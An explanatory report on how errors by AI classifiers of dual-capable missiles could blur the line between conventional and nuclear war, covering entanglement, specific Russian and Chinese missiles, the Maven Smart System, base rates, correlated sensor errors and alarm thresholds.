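# AI classification errors and the line between conventional and nuclear war

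## Weapons and sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states use much of the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war. The same type of missile may carry a high-explosive or a nuclear warhead, and the same satellite may detect both kinds of attack. Militaries increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise such weapons and the attacks that involve them. A wrong identification could, in principle, lead a state to answer a conventional attack with a nuclear weapon, though this has never happened.

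Ukrainian officials first called the missile that struck the city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024 an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the type at the core of Russia's land-based nuclear force. Later that day the Pentagon called it an intermediate-range missile with a conventional warhead. *Ukraine conflict* (Roaten, Fiorenza and Brown, 2024) reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman attributed the disagreement to the two types' similar flightpaths and high trajectories. It adds that NATO radars in Poland and Romania would have had the missile in view. Russia calls the missile Oreshnik, and it can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, according to *Russian Army Claims Oreshnik Missile Struck Aircraft Repair Plant in Lviv Region* (The Moscow Times, 2026). By September 2026 Russia had fired it at Ukraine three times (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine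 three times*).

American officials had more than the radar track to go on. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow had sent Washington an automatic notification 30 minutes before the launch, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). Suppose that notice had not come, and software had done the initial sorting of the radar data. Could an imperfect classifier (a program that assigns an observed object or event to one of a set of categories) lead a state to treat a conventional act as a nuclear one? Researchers can measure how often classifiers make errors, but predictions of how a government would respond to one rest mostly on argument, with some evidence from past scares.

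In this report, a dual-use system is a weapon, sensor or network with both conventional and nuclear missions, and a dual-capable weapon is a missile or aircraft that can deliver either kind of warhead. Writers on nuclear risk use "dual-use" in this sense. For example, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, applies it to command and communication systems that serve both nuclear and conventional warfare in *For Better or For Worse* (2019). In export control, the term instead describes goods and software with both civilian and military uses, including image classifiers.

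### Three forms of entanglement

Specialists call the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces entanglement. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume by American, Russian and Chinese authors, distinguishes three forms: dual-capable weapons, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces and their support systems, and conventional threats to nuclear forces and the systems that control them.

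Russia's Iskander is the standard example of a dual-capable weapon. It launches short-range ballistic and cruise missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads. Russia has used it for conventional strikes on Ukraine, and Iskander units trained for nuclear missions in the summer of 2024 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). Nearly every launcher or aircraft that Russia has for its non-strategic (broadly, shorter-range) nuclear weapons is dual-capable. This makes the nuclear warheads hard to count, because assigning one to each launcher or aircraft would probably overestimate the arsenal. Other weapons have separate but nearly identical conventional and nuclear versions, such as Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, which is conventional, and the nuclear Kh-102.

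The American B-52 bomber poses the problem in another way, because the government can order a change in its role. Of the Air Force's 76 B-52Hs, 30 carry only conventional weapons, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Air Force had converted those 30 to comply with New START, a US–Russian arms control treaty that expired in February 2026. Nautilus Institute's *After New START* explains that a December 2024 law allows the Air Force to convert them back, and the Air Force says it is ready to do so. Information about which bombers are conventional may therefore become outdated. An earlier treaty, START I, required both sides to keep nuclear and conventional bombers distinguishable. *Paint the B-52s Brightly* (Parthemore and Dill, 2024) lists some of the outward signs that the two governments agreed on, including whether a B-52G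 had strakelets, small aerodynamic surfaces on the wing.

Sensors and networks also overlap. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks and can trigger missile defences, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2025. These satellites are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. NC3 consists of the facilities, equipment, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. Its boundary is hard to draw. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into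 the nuclear ones or could feed into them.

The two sides can interpret an attack on a dual-use satellite differently. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider destroying US early-warning satellites in a conventional war so that its conventional missiles can reach targets in the region. Acton and colleagues warn that Washington might see this as a deliberate attempt to weaken its defences against Chinese ICBMs.

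Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces directly. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent drones against five Russian air bases. According to Kristensen and colleagues, satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers and four destroyed Tu-22M3s, all of nuclear-capable types. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised the year before, lists conditions for possible nuclear use that include attacks on critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and "reliable data" on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the drone attack. Its restraint is evidence that such doctrines do not trigger nuclear use automatically, although there seems to have been little doubt at the time about what kind of attack it was.

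Like bombers, early-warning radars and satellites are exposed. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) judge that these sensors are vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons, precise conventional missiles and perhaps cyberattack. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) discusses this danger at length.

Analysts disagree about why states leave their conventional and nuclear forces entangled. Parthemore and Dill think that Russia values the ambiguity, partly because it offsets the weakness of its conventional forces. The Russian contributors to the 2017 volume, who discuss bases rather than weapons, say that nuclear and conventional forces are located together for economy and administrative convenience. The Chinese contributors say that China did not entangle its forces to protect the conventional ones, but has since noticed the protection and become reluctant to give it up. If they are right, entanglement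 may last even where nobody planned it.

### Escalation and the time to correct an error

Escalation is deliberate when a state means to escalate. It is inadvertent when a state's intentional act leads to escalation it did not foresee, usually because the act crosses a line that matters to the opponent. It is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised action. SIPRI uses these definitions, and most of the literature draws the same distinctions.

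Escalation caused by a misidentified missile is hard to classify as either inadvertent or accidental. The state that fired a conventional missile did so deliberately but expected no nuclear reply, so for that state the escalation is inadvertent. The state that replied also acted deliberately, but on a false belief, which looks more like a mistaken action. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, calls such escalation "inadvertent", provided that nobody intended the misidentification. This seems the better choice, since it reserves "accidental" for launches that result from a fault or that no leader authorised. The proviso matters in cases like the strike on Dnipro. Roaten and colleagues concluded that the strike was probably more a political signal than a military operation, so Moscow may have wanted opponents to see a nuclear threat in such a missile.

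The harm an identification error can do depends heavily on how soon the state that made it could fire. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this, and Russia's silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes. In 2020, Acton judged that only these two states could begin a nuclear response before incoming weapons explode. Any other state would learn from the explosion whether a warhead was nuclear before it could respond.

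Defenders have little time to study a missile in flight. *Oreshnik*, a profile of the missile by CSIS, another Washington think tank, says its flight to Dnipro reportedly took 15 minutes. Before the strike near Lviv in January 2026, Ukraine declared a missile threat at about 11:30 p.m. and the missile hit at 11:47, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Claims Oreshnik Ballistic Missile Strike on Suburb of Lviv*. That alert was for a potential launch, so defenders may have had less than 17 minutes to study the missile in the air.

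In a Carnegie Endowment article (2019), Acton wrote that a state might use those minutes to fire back or might wait for the detonation, and that it is hard to know which. He sees more danger in errors about missiles that are still on the ground. Such an error can last much longer than a missile's flight, which gives analysts more time to correct it but also gives leaders more time to act on it.

A no-first-use policy, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, is a limited safeguard against classification errors, because the promise no longer applies if the state mistakes a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Storing warheads away from deployed launchers, which usually goes with the policy, helps more. China and India typically do this in peacetime, so they would need longer to fire and might discover the error in that time. France makes no such promise, but it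 has no launch-on-warning posture either, and SIPRI also counts it among the slower states.

Warhead storage also offers a clue to whether an Iskander is nuclear. Analysts have long thought that Russia keeps its non-strategic warheads in central depots. In December 2024 President Putin spoke of keeping non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert", but it is unclear whether he meant the launchers or the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally mates warheads with launchers. If it does not, an Iskander launched without any earlier movement of warheads from a depot is probably conventional, but a picture of the missile in flight would not show whether such movement had occurred.

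### The two ways to be wrong

A classifier that looks for nuclear weapons can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Classifier reports "nuclear" | Classifier reports "conventional" |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapon is nuclear** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **The weapon is conventional** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Acton calls false alarms "false positives" and misses "false negatives", and finds both in the Cold War record. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, along with nuclear warheads for them. US intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, which was a miss. In 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, a false alarm that helped bring about a US nuclear alert. Human analysts made both errors, so these cases show that misidentification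 happens and has consequences, but not how often a machine would make such errors.

Accuracy, the figure that developers most often quote, merges the two errors into one number:

accuracy = (correct alarms + correct rejections) ÷ all cases

Two programs that are each 90% accurate can make very different errors. In a set of 50 nuclear and 50 conventional missiles, one program might identify every nuclear missile but mistake ten conventional missiles for nuclear ones, while the other identifies every conventional missile but misses ten nuclear ones. No sensible commander would treat the two as interchangeable. Accuracy can be even less informative when few of the missiles are nuclear. If only 10 of the 100 are, a program that labels every missile conventional, without looking at any data, misses all the nuclear ones but is still 90% accurate.

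The balance between missed nuclear weapons and false alarms is partly a choice. Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be before the system reports a nuclear weapon. Lowering that threshold catches more real nuclear weapons but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Which error is worse depends on whether the missile has been launched. Acton argues that once a missile is in flight, mistaking a nuclear warhead for a conventional one cannot add to the risk of escalation, whereas the opposite mistake can. Before launch, missing a nuclear warhead is dangerous too, because a state may bomb a launcher it would have left alone if it had known the warhead was nuclear.

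### From sensor to decision

A wrong label can lead to nuclear use only through four stages. First, a radar, camera or infrared satellite records something, often incompletely. A classifier then assigns the record a category and a score. Next, an operator or analyst accepts the result, questions it or passes it on. Finally, political leaders decide what to do.

An AI classifier outside the nuclear system can still affect a nuclear decision. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But he thought it almost certain that AI would enter the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapon systems around them. Errors there could spread from one system to the next. According to Kristensen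 and colleagues, a launch order from Russia's president needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. Leaders making such a decision, in Russia or elsewhere, might not know that AI had supplied some of their information.

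## What AI is asked to recognise, and what sensors cannot show

Missile-warning systems, which detect launches, and image-recognition systems, which detect weapons on the ground, can both misidentify a weapon. Their software can often identify the type of missile, but it is harder to tell whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead. For some dual-capable weapons, the sensor data do not contain that information.

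### Missile warning

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect while its engine burns. Infrared satellites register the hot exhaust as a bright point against the Earth. A fire or sunlight on high cloud can look similar, so software compares successive readings and links the points that fit the motion of one object into a track, a record of the object's position and speed. Unlike a fire, which stays in place, a missile accelerates for a few minutes and then fades when its engine stops.

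The track also helps identify the missile, because boosters differ in burn time and brightness. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how a system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

To predict the impact area, the software uses the missile's speed and direction when the engine stops. From then on a simple ballistic missile coasts under gravity. Over short distances, and ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its range is

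range = v² × sin(2θ) ÷ g

where v is the speed at burnout, θ is the angle of climb and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Since range grows with the square of speed, a 1% error in the estimated speed moves the predicted impact point of a 1,000-kilometre shot by about 20 kilometres. That could be the distance between a base with nuclear forces and a base without them. Further tracking narrows the estimate, unless the weapon can steer. In July 2021 China tested a glide vehicle on a system that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, note that such a weapon could in theory release its payload unexpectedly, with little time for detection.

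Radar provides a check on the satellites. It detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight that causes a false infrared reading should not also produce a radar echo. The check comes later than the satellite warning, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. According to the Pentagon, China's early-warning satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

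By the end of this process, operators have a launch point, a probable missile type, and an expected place and time of impact, but no measurement of what is inside the warhead.

### Image recognition and the Maven Smart System

Image recognition starts with a detector, which marks each part of a picture that resembles the objects in its training examples. A classifier then scores each marked object against a fixed list of categories. Many classifiers convert their raw scores, z, into numbers that add up to 1:

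score for category k = exp(z for category k) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all categories)

Because the scores must add up to 1, a launcher of a type not on the list still receives scores for the listed types, and one of those may be high. The software discards objects that score below a threshold and combines the rest with other data, such as radar images and intercepted signals. This combination of data, called fusion, helps most when the sources are independent, and two drones filming the same inflatable decoy are not independent sources.

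The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, the US Department of Defense's main AI platform, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the platform from Project Maven, the wider programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The programme's vision models search live satellite or drone video for potential targets, and the platform displays each detection in a yellow box on a map-based screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then compare available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order an attack from the same screen.

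Maven's users had far more images than they could examine. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Maven also combines data that analysts once had to gather from separate terminals. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since risen significantly. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

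Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps widened access across its own ranks (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Public information may not keep pace with this growth. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees Maven appears to have a new name, and that experts have urged it to publish more of what it used to disclose.

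Public accounts of Maven concern conventional operations, but its errors could reach nuclear decisions by two routes. The first is the network around it. Maven is a core part of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The 2022 strategy for that plan made integrating NC3 one of its five lines of effort, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The integration may be far from complete, since government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the wider plan.

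Classification errors can also spread through summaries. Large language models in Maven can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. If the vision software has mislabelled some launchers, a summary based on those labels will repeat the mistake, and its readers may never look at the original pictures. Shanahan wants governments to trace such indirect influences, and he names Maven's vision models among the seemingly unrelated tools that could affect nuclear decisions.

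### AI in early warning today

Most of the public detail about AI in nuclear warning concerns the United States. Agahi writes that existing US systems use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and that people interpret the results. "Semi-automated" need not mean AI in the modern sense, since a fixed rule that flags any object above a certain speed is also automated.

Other uses were still in development when officials last described them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence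 data and find connections that analysts might miss. Signature matching and software to check sensor readings for signs of a fault are still proposals.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon continues to bring AI into NC3 cybersecurity.

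Much less is certain about Russia and China. In 2026, SIPRI described the extent of AI in NC3 as increasingly uncertain. A year earlier, Shanahan found no signs that any nuclear-armed state, including Russia and China, intended to put AI directly into NC3, but secrecy limits how reassuring that finding is. China is improving its sensors. The Pentagon reports that China probably had five early-warning satellites in early 2025 and that its missile force practises launching on warning. Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of policy. Faster warning would give China and Russia a motive to automate the analysis of their data, but this does not show that either has done so.

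China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. But a state could keep that promise and still let software sort the data its leaders rely on.

### Would AI make warning safer?

Supporters of AI in missile warning hope mainly that it will give leaders more time to think while a missile is in flight, because software can process satellite and radar data faster than people can. If China's figures are typical, an alert already reaches commanders within a few minutes, so faster processing could save a few minutes at most, though that would still matter on a 15-minute flight.

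AI might also reduce mistakes, because it does not get tired and applies the same test to every track. Agahi adds that software could recognise a faulty sensor by its unusual readings, which would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Even Shanahan, who thinks the risks of faster decisions and reduced human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, accepts that better warning and more consistent tracking could help stabilise relations between nuclear-armed states.

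One argument against AI is that officials need to know the political and military situation to decide whether a launch is a threat, and a program that analyses heat and radar echoes may not have that information. Agahi also points to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a warning about intelligence that nobody has adequately checked. Shanahan worries about opponents manipulating the data, and argues that nuclear operations require an absolute standard of reliability.

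It is also unclear who would get to use the time that AI saves. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled missile defence as a sequence of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in the moderate ones, and the high-stress scenario was fully automated. That design is sensible for shooting down a missile, where a mistake might waste an interceptor, but in nuclear warning human judgement may matter most when there is least time to decide.

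These arguments support some uses better than others. A program that rejects false missile tracks has a well-defined task, and its developers can test it on real launches because they eventually find out what each object was. Developers of a program meant to identify nuclear warheads would have almost no confirmed examples to test it on. According to Acton, nuclear-armed states have not tested their delivery systems with live nuclear warheads for decades, and China, Russia and the United States appear never to load nuclear warheads onto dual-capable weapons in peacetime.

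### When both warheads give the same signal

Even unlimited examples would not help if the nuclear and conventional versions of a missile looked the same to the sensors. Let x stand for everything the sensors record about one launch, such as its brightness, track and radar echo. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(nuclear | x) = P(x | nuclear) × P(nuclear) ÷ P(x)

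The left side is the probability that the missile is nuclear, given x. If both versions are equally likely to produce x, then P(x | nuclear) equals P(x). The two cancel, which leaves

P(nuclear | x) = P(nuclear)

This is the share of nuclear warheads in the force. The sensors have identified the type of missile but provided no information about its warhead.

Take a force of 100 such missiles, 20 of them nuclear. These are the results of three simple rules:

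| Rule | Nuclear missiles caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every missile conventional | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |
| Call a random fifth of each kind nuclear | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68% |
| Call every missile nuclear | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% |

No program that relies on x can be expected to do better than the first rule's 80%. Any rule that catches some fraction of the nuclear missiles must, on average, raise false alarms for the same fraction of the conventional ones. Statisticians call the remaining error irreducible because neither a larger neural network nor more data of the same kind can remove it. A program whose scores accurately reflected x would give every missile a score of 0.2, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the missiles apart.

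Somebody still has to decide how to treat the missile. If there is a 20% chance that it is nuclear, treating it as conventional does less expected harm only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. Before launch, leaders may well think a miss is much worse than that. Acton considers it reasonable, from a military point of view, for them to assume that ambiguous weapons are nuclear. US leaders did so during the Cuban missile crisis, when they assumed that nuclear warheads were available for Soviet IL-28 bombers and MiG-21 fighters in Cuba, although they knew they had little evidence for it. So a false alarm can arise even when the classifier's uncertainty estimate is correct.

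The formula depends on two assumptions that rarely hold exactly. One is that nuclear and conventional warheads produce identical signals. But the warheads may differ in weight, which affects how far a missile can fly. US intelligence reportedly estimates that Russia's SSC-8 cruise missile can travel 2,000 kilometres with a conventional warhead and 2,350 kilometres with a nuclear one. If those estimates are right, a flight of 2,200 kilometres would suggest a nuclear warhead, but a missile that flew 1,500 kilometres could be carrying either.

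The other assumption concerns the share of nuclear warheads among the missiles that a state might fire in the situation at hand, which can be very different from the share in its whole stockpile. It might be close to zero in the first days of a conventional war and much higher after a nuclear threat. No sensor measures this share, so analysts have to judge it from what they know about the opponent's plans.

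### China's DF-26

China's DF-26 resembles the worked example. It is a road-mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam and all of India, and it can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The Pentagon estimates that China had 18 launchers in 2018, and 300 launchers and 550 missiles in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that perhaps 100 nuclear warheads are available for the missiles.

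If those figures are right, about 18% of the missiles could have a nuclear warhead. The share of launchers with a nuclear role is higher, roughly a third under the assumption used in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, a table in the same article. A program that called every DF-26 conventional would be right for about 82% of missiles and about 67% of launchers, if every launcher with a nuclear role counted as nuclear. The warhead estimate is very uncertain, and the Pentagon's launcher count may include bases that are not yet finished.

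It is not clear how similar the nuclear and conventional DF-26s are. Some sources describe a "fast switch" design that lets crews change the warhead, possibly even after loading the missile onto its launcher. If so, pictures of the missile would be of little use in identifying its warhead. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the need for special hardware, software and personnel limits the nuclear role to some units. The Pentagon lists three variants, and in September 2025 China displayed a conventional one called the DF-26D. An image classifier could help if the variants have visible differences.

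An older Chinese missile, the DF-21, did have such differences. Acton wrote in 2020 that satellite images could distinguish its conventional C and D versions from the nuclear DF-21A if US satellites were working normally and China was not attempting deception. The Pentagon's reports no longer list the DF-21A as operational, and the DF-26 may have taken over its role. If it has, telling China's nuclear and conventional regional missiles apart has probably become harder, even as image recognition has improved.

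In China, a launcher's brigade used to be another clue to whether its missile was nuclear. When Acton wrote, China's missile force appeared to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, and he warned that the DF-26 might end this practice. One DF-26 brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly now has both roles, so knowing that a launcher is based there no longer shows which kind of missile it carries.

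Analysts have changed their assessment of the DF-17, a shorter-range Chinese missile with a glide vehicle. In 2020 Acton cited reports that at least part of US intelligence considered it dual-capable. The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that it might carry nuclear warheads, but later reports describe it only as a conventional weapon, and Kristensen and colleagues do not count it as nuclear. Even a classifier that recognised every DF-17 correctly throughout those years would have relied on analysts for the label "dual-capable" or "conventional".

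In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton explains why a mistake about the DF-26 could be dangerous. If China deployed conventional DF-26s during a war and US intelligence took them for nuclear ones, Washington would wrongly believe that China had greatly escalated the conflict.

### Clues before launch

Before a launch, analysts can look at clues other than the missile itself. The table lists clues that Acton discusses and why they can mislead.

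| Clue | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escort vehicles and security equipment | Extra protection for a nuclear warhead | A state can give conventional launchers the same escort as a deception |
| Storage sites | A launcher loaded at a nuclear depot is probably nuclear-armed | Observers may miss the loading, and the depot may be empty |
| Warhead transport vehicles | A DF-26 that meets one is probably nuclear-armed | Crews may attach the warhead underground |
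| Specially trained troops | The unit probably has a nuclear role | The troops may be there only in case warheads arrive |
| Home brigade | Many Chinese brigades appear to have a single role | Some launchers may belong to a mixed brigade or move to another region |

An invented example shows how much such a clue could add. Again, 20 of 100 launchers are nuclear-armed. Observers report a warhead vehicle near 12 of the nuclear launchers and, mistakenly, near 4 of the 80 conventional ones. A launcher with a reported vehicle then has a 75% chance of being nuclear-armed (12 out of 16), and a launcher without one has about a 10% chance (8 out of 84). If the owner hides its vehicles so well that observers find only 2 of the 12, but still make the 4 mistaken reports, the chances become 33% with a report (2 out of 6) and 19% without one (18 out of 94), which is almost the same as the 20% chance before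 anyone looked.

Image recognition may therefore be more useful for finding warhead vehicles and unusual activity at depots than for studying the missile. Kristensen and colleagues report that each regional base of China's missile force has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores and transports nuclear warheads, and that other regiments may help to move them by road and rail. But a launcher's presence near such a unit proves little. In March 2022 about 24 DF-26 launchers took part in an exercise in a valley close to one of these units, but they may have been there only to visit a training centre.

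There is similar uncertainty about Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia has renovated a military site there whose partly buried bunkers and triple fencing would suit the storage of nuclear warheads. According to Acton, images of the site show that Russia could store warheads there, but not that it does.

Clues about some weapons can also mislead analysts about others nearby. US intelligence missed the nuclear cruise missiles in Cuba in 1962 for this reason. Analysts had correctly identified conventional cruise missiles at four sites, and they assumed that the nuclear ones, which had nearly identical airframes and were still in crates, were also conventional. Software trained only on pictures of the conventional version could make the same error.

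Acton thinks the most reliable method would be to follow every launcher continuously from the moment its crew loads the warhead. This would be very difficult, because a Chinese military textbook recommends moving missiles at night, under cloud or when no satellite is overhead, and crews can also hide them in tunnels. A single gap in the record might be long enough for a crew to change the warhead.

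Accurate recognition would also be dangerous, because an opponent could use the same data to identify what a launcher carries and to target it. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably locate mobile launchers, their owner might doubt its ability to retaliate after an attack, and both sides would have more reason to strike first. But when states hide their launchers to protect them, they also conceal the evidence that some are conventional.

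Sometimes only a weapon's owner can resolve whether it has a nuclear role. In 1978, photographs from US surveillance flights did not show whether the Soviet MiG-23s in Cuba were a conventional export model or a nuclear-capable version, because the main differences were in engine parts and weapon fittings that were not visible from the air. The doubt lasted until February 1979, when a Cuban military magazine published detailed pictures and the CIA concluded that the aircraft were the conventional model.

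Inspectors have also measured warheads directly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Both missiles were nuclear, so the test distinguished one nuclear warhead from another, and inspectors needed the owner's permission to bring equipment close. A satellite cannot make this measurement because the atmosphere absorbs the neutrons long before they reach orbit.

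## How small error rates produce false nuclear alarms

Sensors often cannot distinguish a nuclear missile from a conventional one. Even if they nearly always could, most of their nuclear alarms might still be false. This happens when nuclear missiles are rarer than the classifier's mistakes.

### From error rate to false alarms

In a hypothetical war, the two sides fire 1,000 missiles, only one of them nuclear. (The variations on this example below are also hypothetical.) A classifier catches 99% of nuclear missiles and wrongly flags 1% of conventional ones. It will very probably flag the nuclear missile, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 conventional ones, so about ten of its eleven alarms will be false. An officer who hears an alarm and knows nothing else about the missile should put the chance that it is nuclear at 9%.

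The general rule is again Bayes' theorem, which comes from counting the same missiles in two ways. To find the share of missiles that are both nuclear and flagged, one can start with the share that are nuclear and multiply it by the fraction of those that the classifier flags. Or one can start with the share that it flags and multiply by the fraction of those that are nuclear. Both routes must give the same answer:

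P(nuclear) × P(alarm | nuclear) = P(alarm) × P(nuclear | alarm)

Dividing by P(alarm) leaves the probability that the officer needs. Since alarms come from both kinds of missile, P(alarm) has two parts:

P(nuclear | alarm) = P(alarm | nuclear) × P(nuclear) ÷ [P(alarm | nuclear) × P(nuclear) + P(alarm | conventional) × P(conventional)]

With the numbers above, this is

0.99 × 0.001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

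This classifier sounds an alarm for 99% of nuclear missiles, but only 9% of its alarms come from nuclear missiles. The two figures are easy to confuse, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the classifier as 99% accurate.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given missile is nuclear are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 99, because the classifier is 99 times as likely to flag a nuclear missile as a conventional one. The odds that a flagged missile is nuclear are therefore 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10.

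The chance that an alarm is correct depends heavily on how many of the missiles are nuclear. If 10 of the 1,000 were nuclear, that chance would be 50%, and if 100 were, it would be about 92%. If none were, as in a war that stays conventional throughout, the classifier would still produce about ten alarms, all false.

### When two sensors agree

An obvious remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the two err independently, so a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Both sensors would flag the nuclear missile 98% of the time, but they would both flag a given conventional missile only once in 10,000 times. Requiring both to agree would therefore cut the expected number of false alarms from ten to 0.1. If both sensors flagged a missile, there would be a 91% chance that it was nuclear.

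Most of that gain disappears if the sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that the missile is nuclear when both give an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

A second alarm multiplies the odds after the first alarm by 99 if the sensors' errors are independent, but only by about 2 if the second sensor repeats half of the first's false alarms. Separate accuracy figures would not distinguish the two cases, because each sensor is 99% accurate in every row.

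A silent second sensor is more dependable evidence. If the errors are independent, its silence cancels the first alarm and returns the chance to 1 in 1,000. If the second sensor repeats half of the false alarms, its silence still lowers the chance to about 1 in 500. This holds only while the second sensor is working and positioned to detect the missile.

AI models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Two models trained on the same pictures may both misclassify a launcher that the pictures don't include. Developers often build different classifiers on the same underlying model or clean up the data with the same software, and a flaw in either affects every classifier that uses it. Models can also share an input. If sunlight on a cloud looks like a rocket engine in one satellite's data, ten programs that analyse that data may all report a launch, and their agreement adds almost no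 evidence that one happened.

Measuring how often two sensors raise the same false alarm takes a lot of testing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, testers would need about 10,000 conventional examples to collect 100 false alarms from the first sensor before they could count how many the second repeated. Warning systems instead rely mainly on physically different sensors, such as infrared satellites and radar.

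### Where to set the threshold

A commander who finds ten false alarms too many can raise the threshold, but this increases the chance of missing the nuclear missile. The table assumes that the scores of nuclear and conventional missiles follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold produces the error rates in the example.

| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Chance of missing the nuclear missile | Chance that an alarm is correct |
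|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 18% | 89% |

Whether to act on the alarm depends on what the response would be. With a 9% chance that the missile is nuclear, acting does less expected harm than ignoring the alarm only if ignoring a real nuclear attack is more than about ten times as bad as acting on a false alarm. If the response is to start the engines of some bombers, a false alarm does little harm and the condition is easy to meet. If the response is to launch nuclear weapons, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and it is hard to see how ignoring a real attack could be ten times worse.

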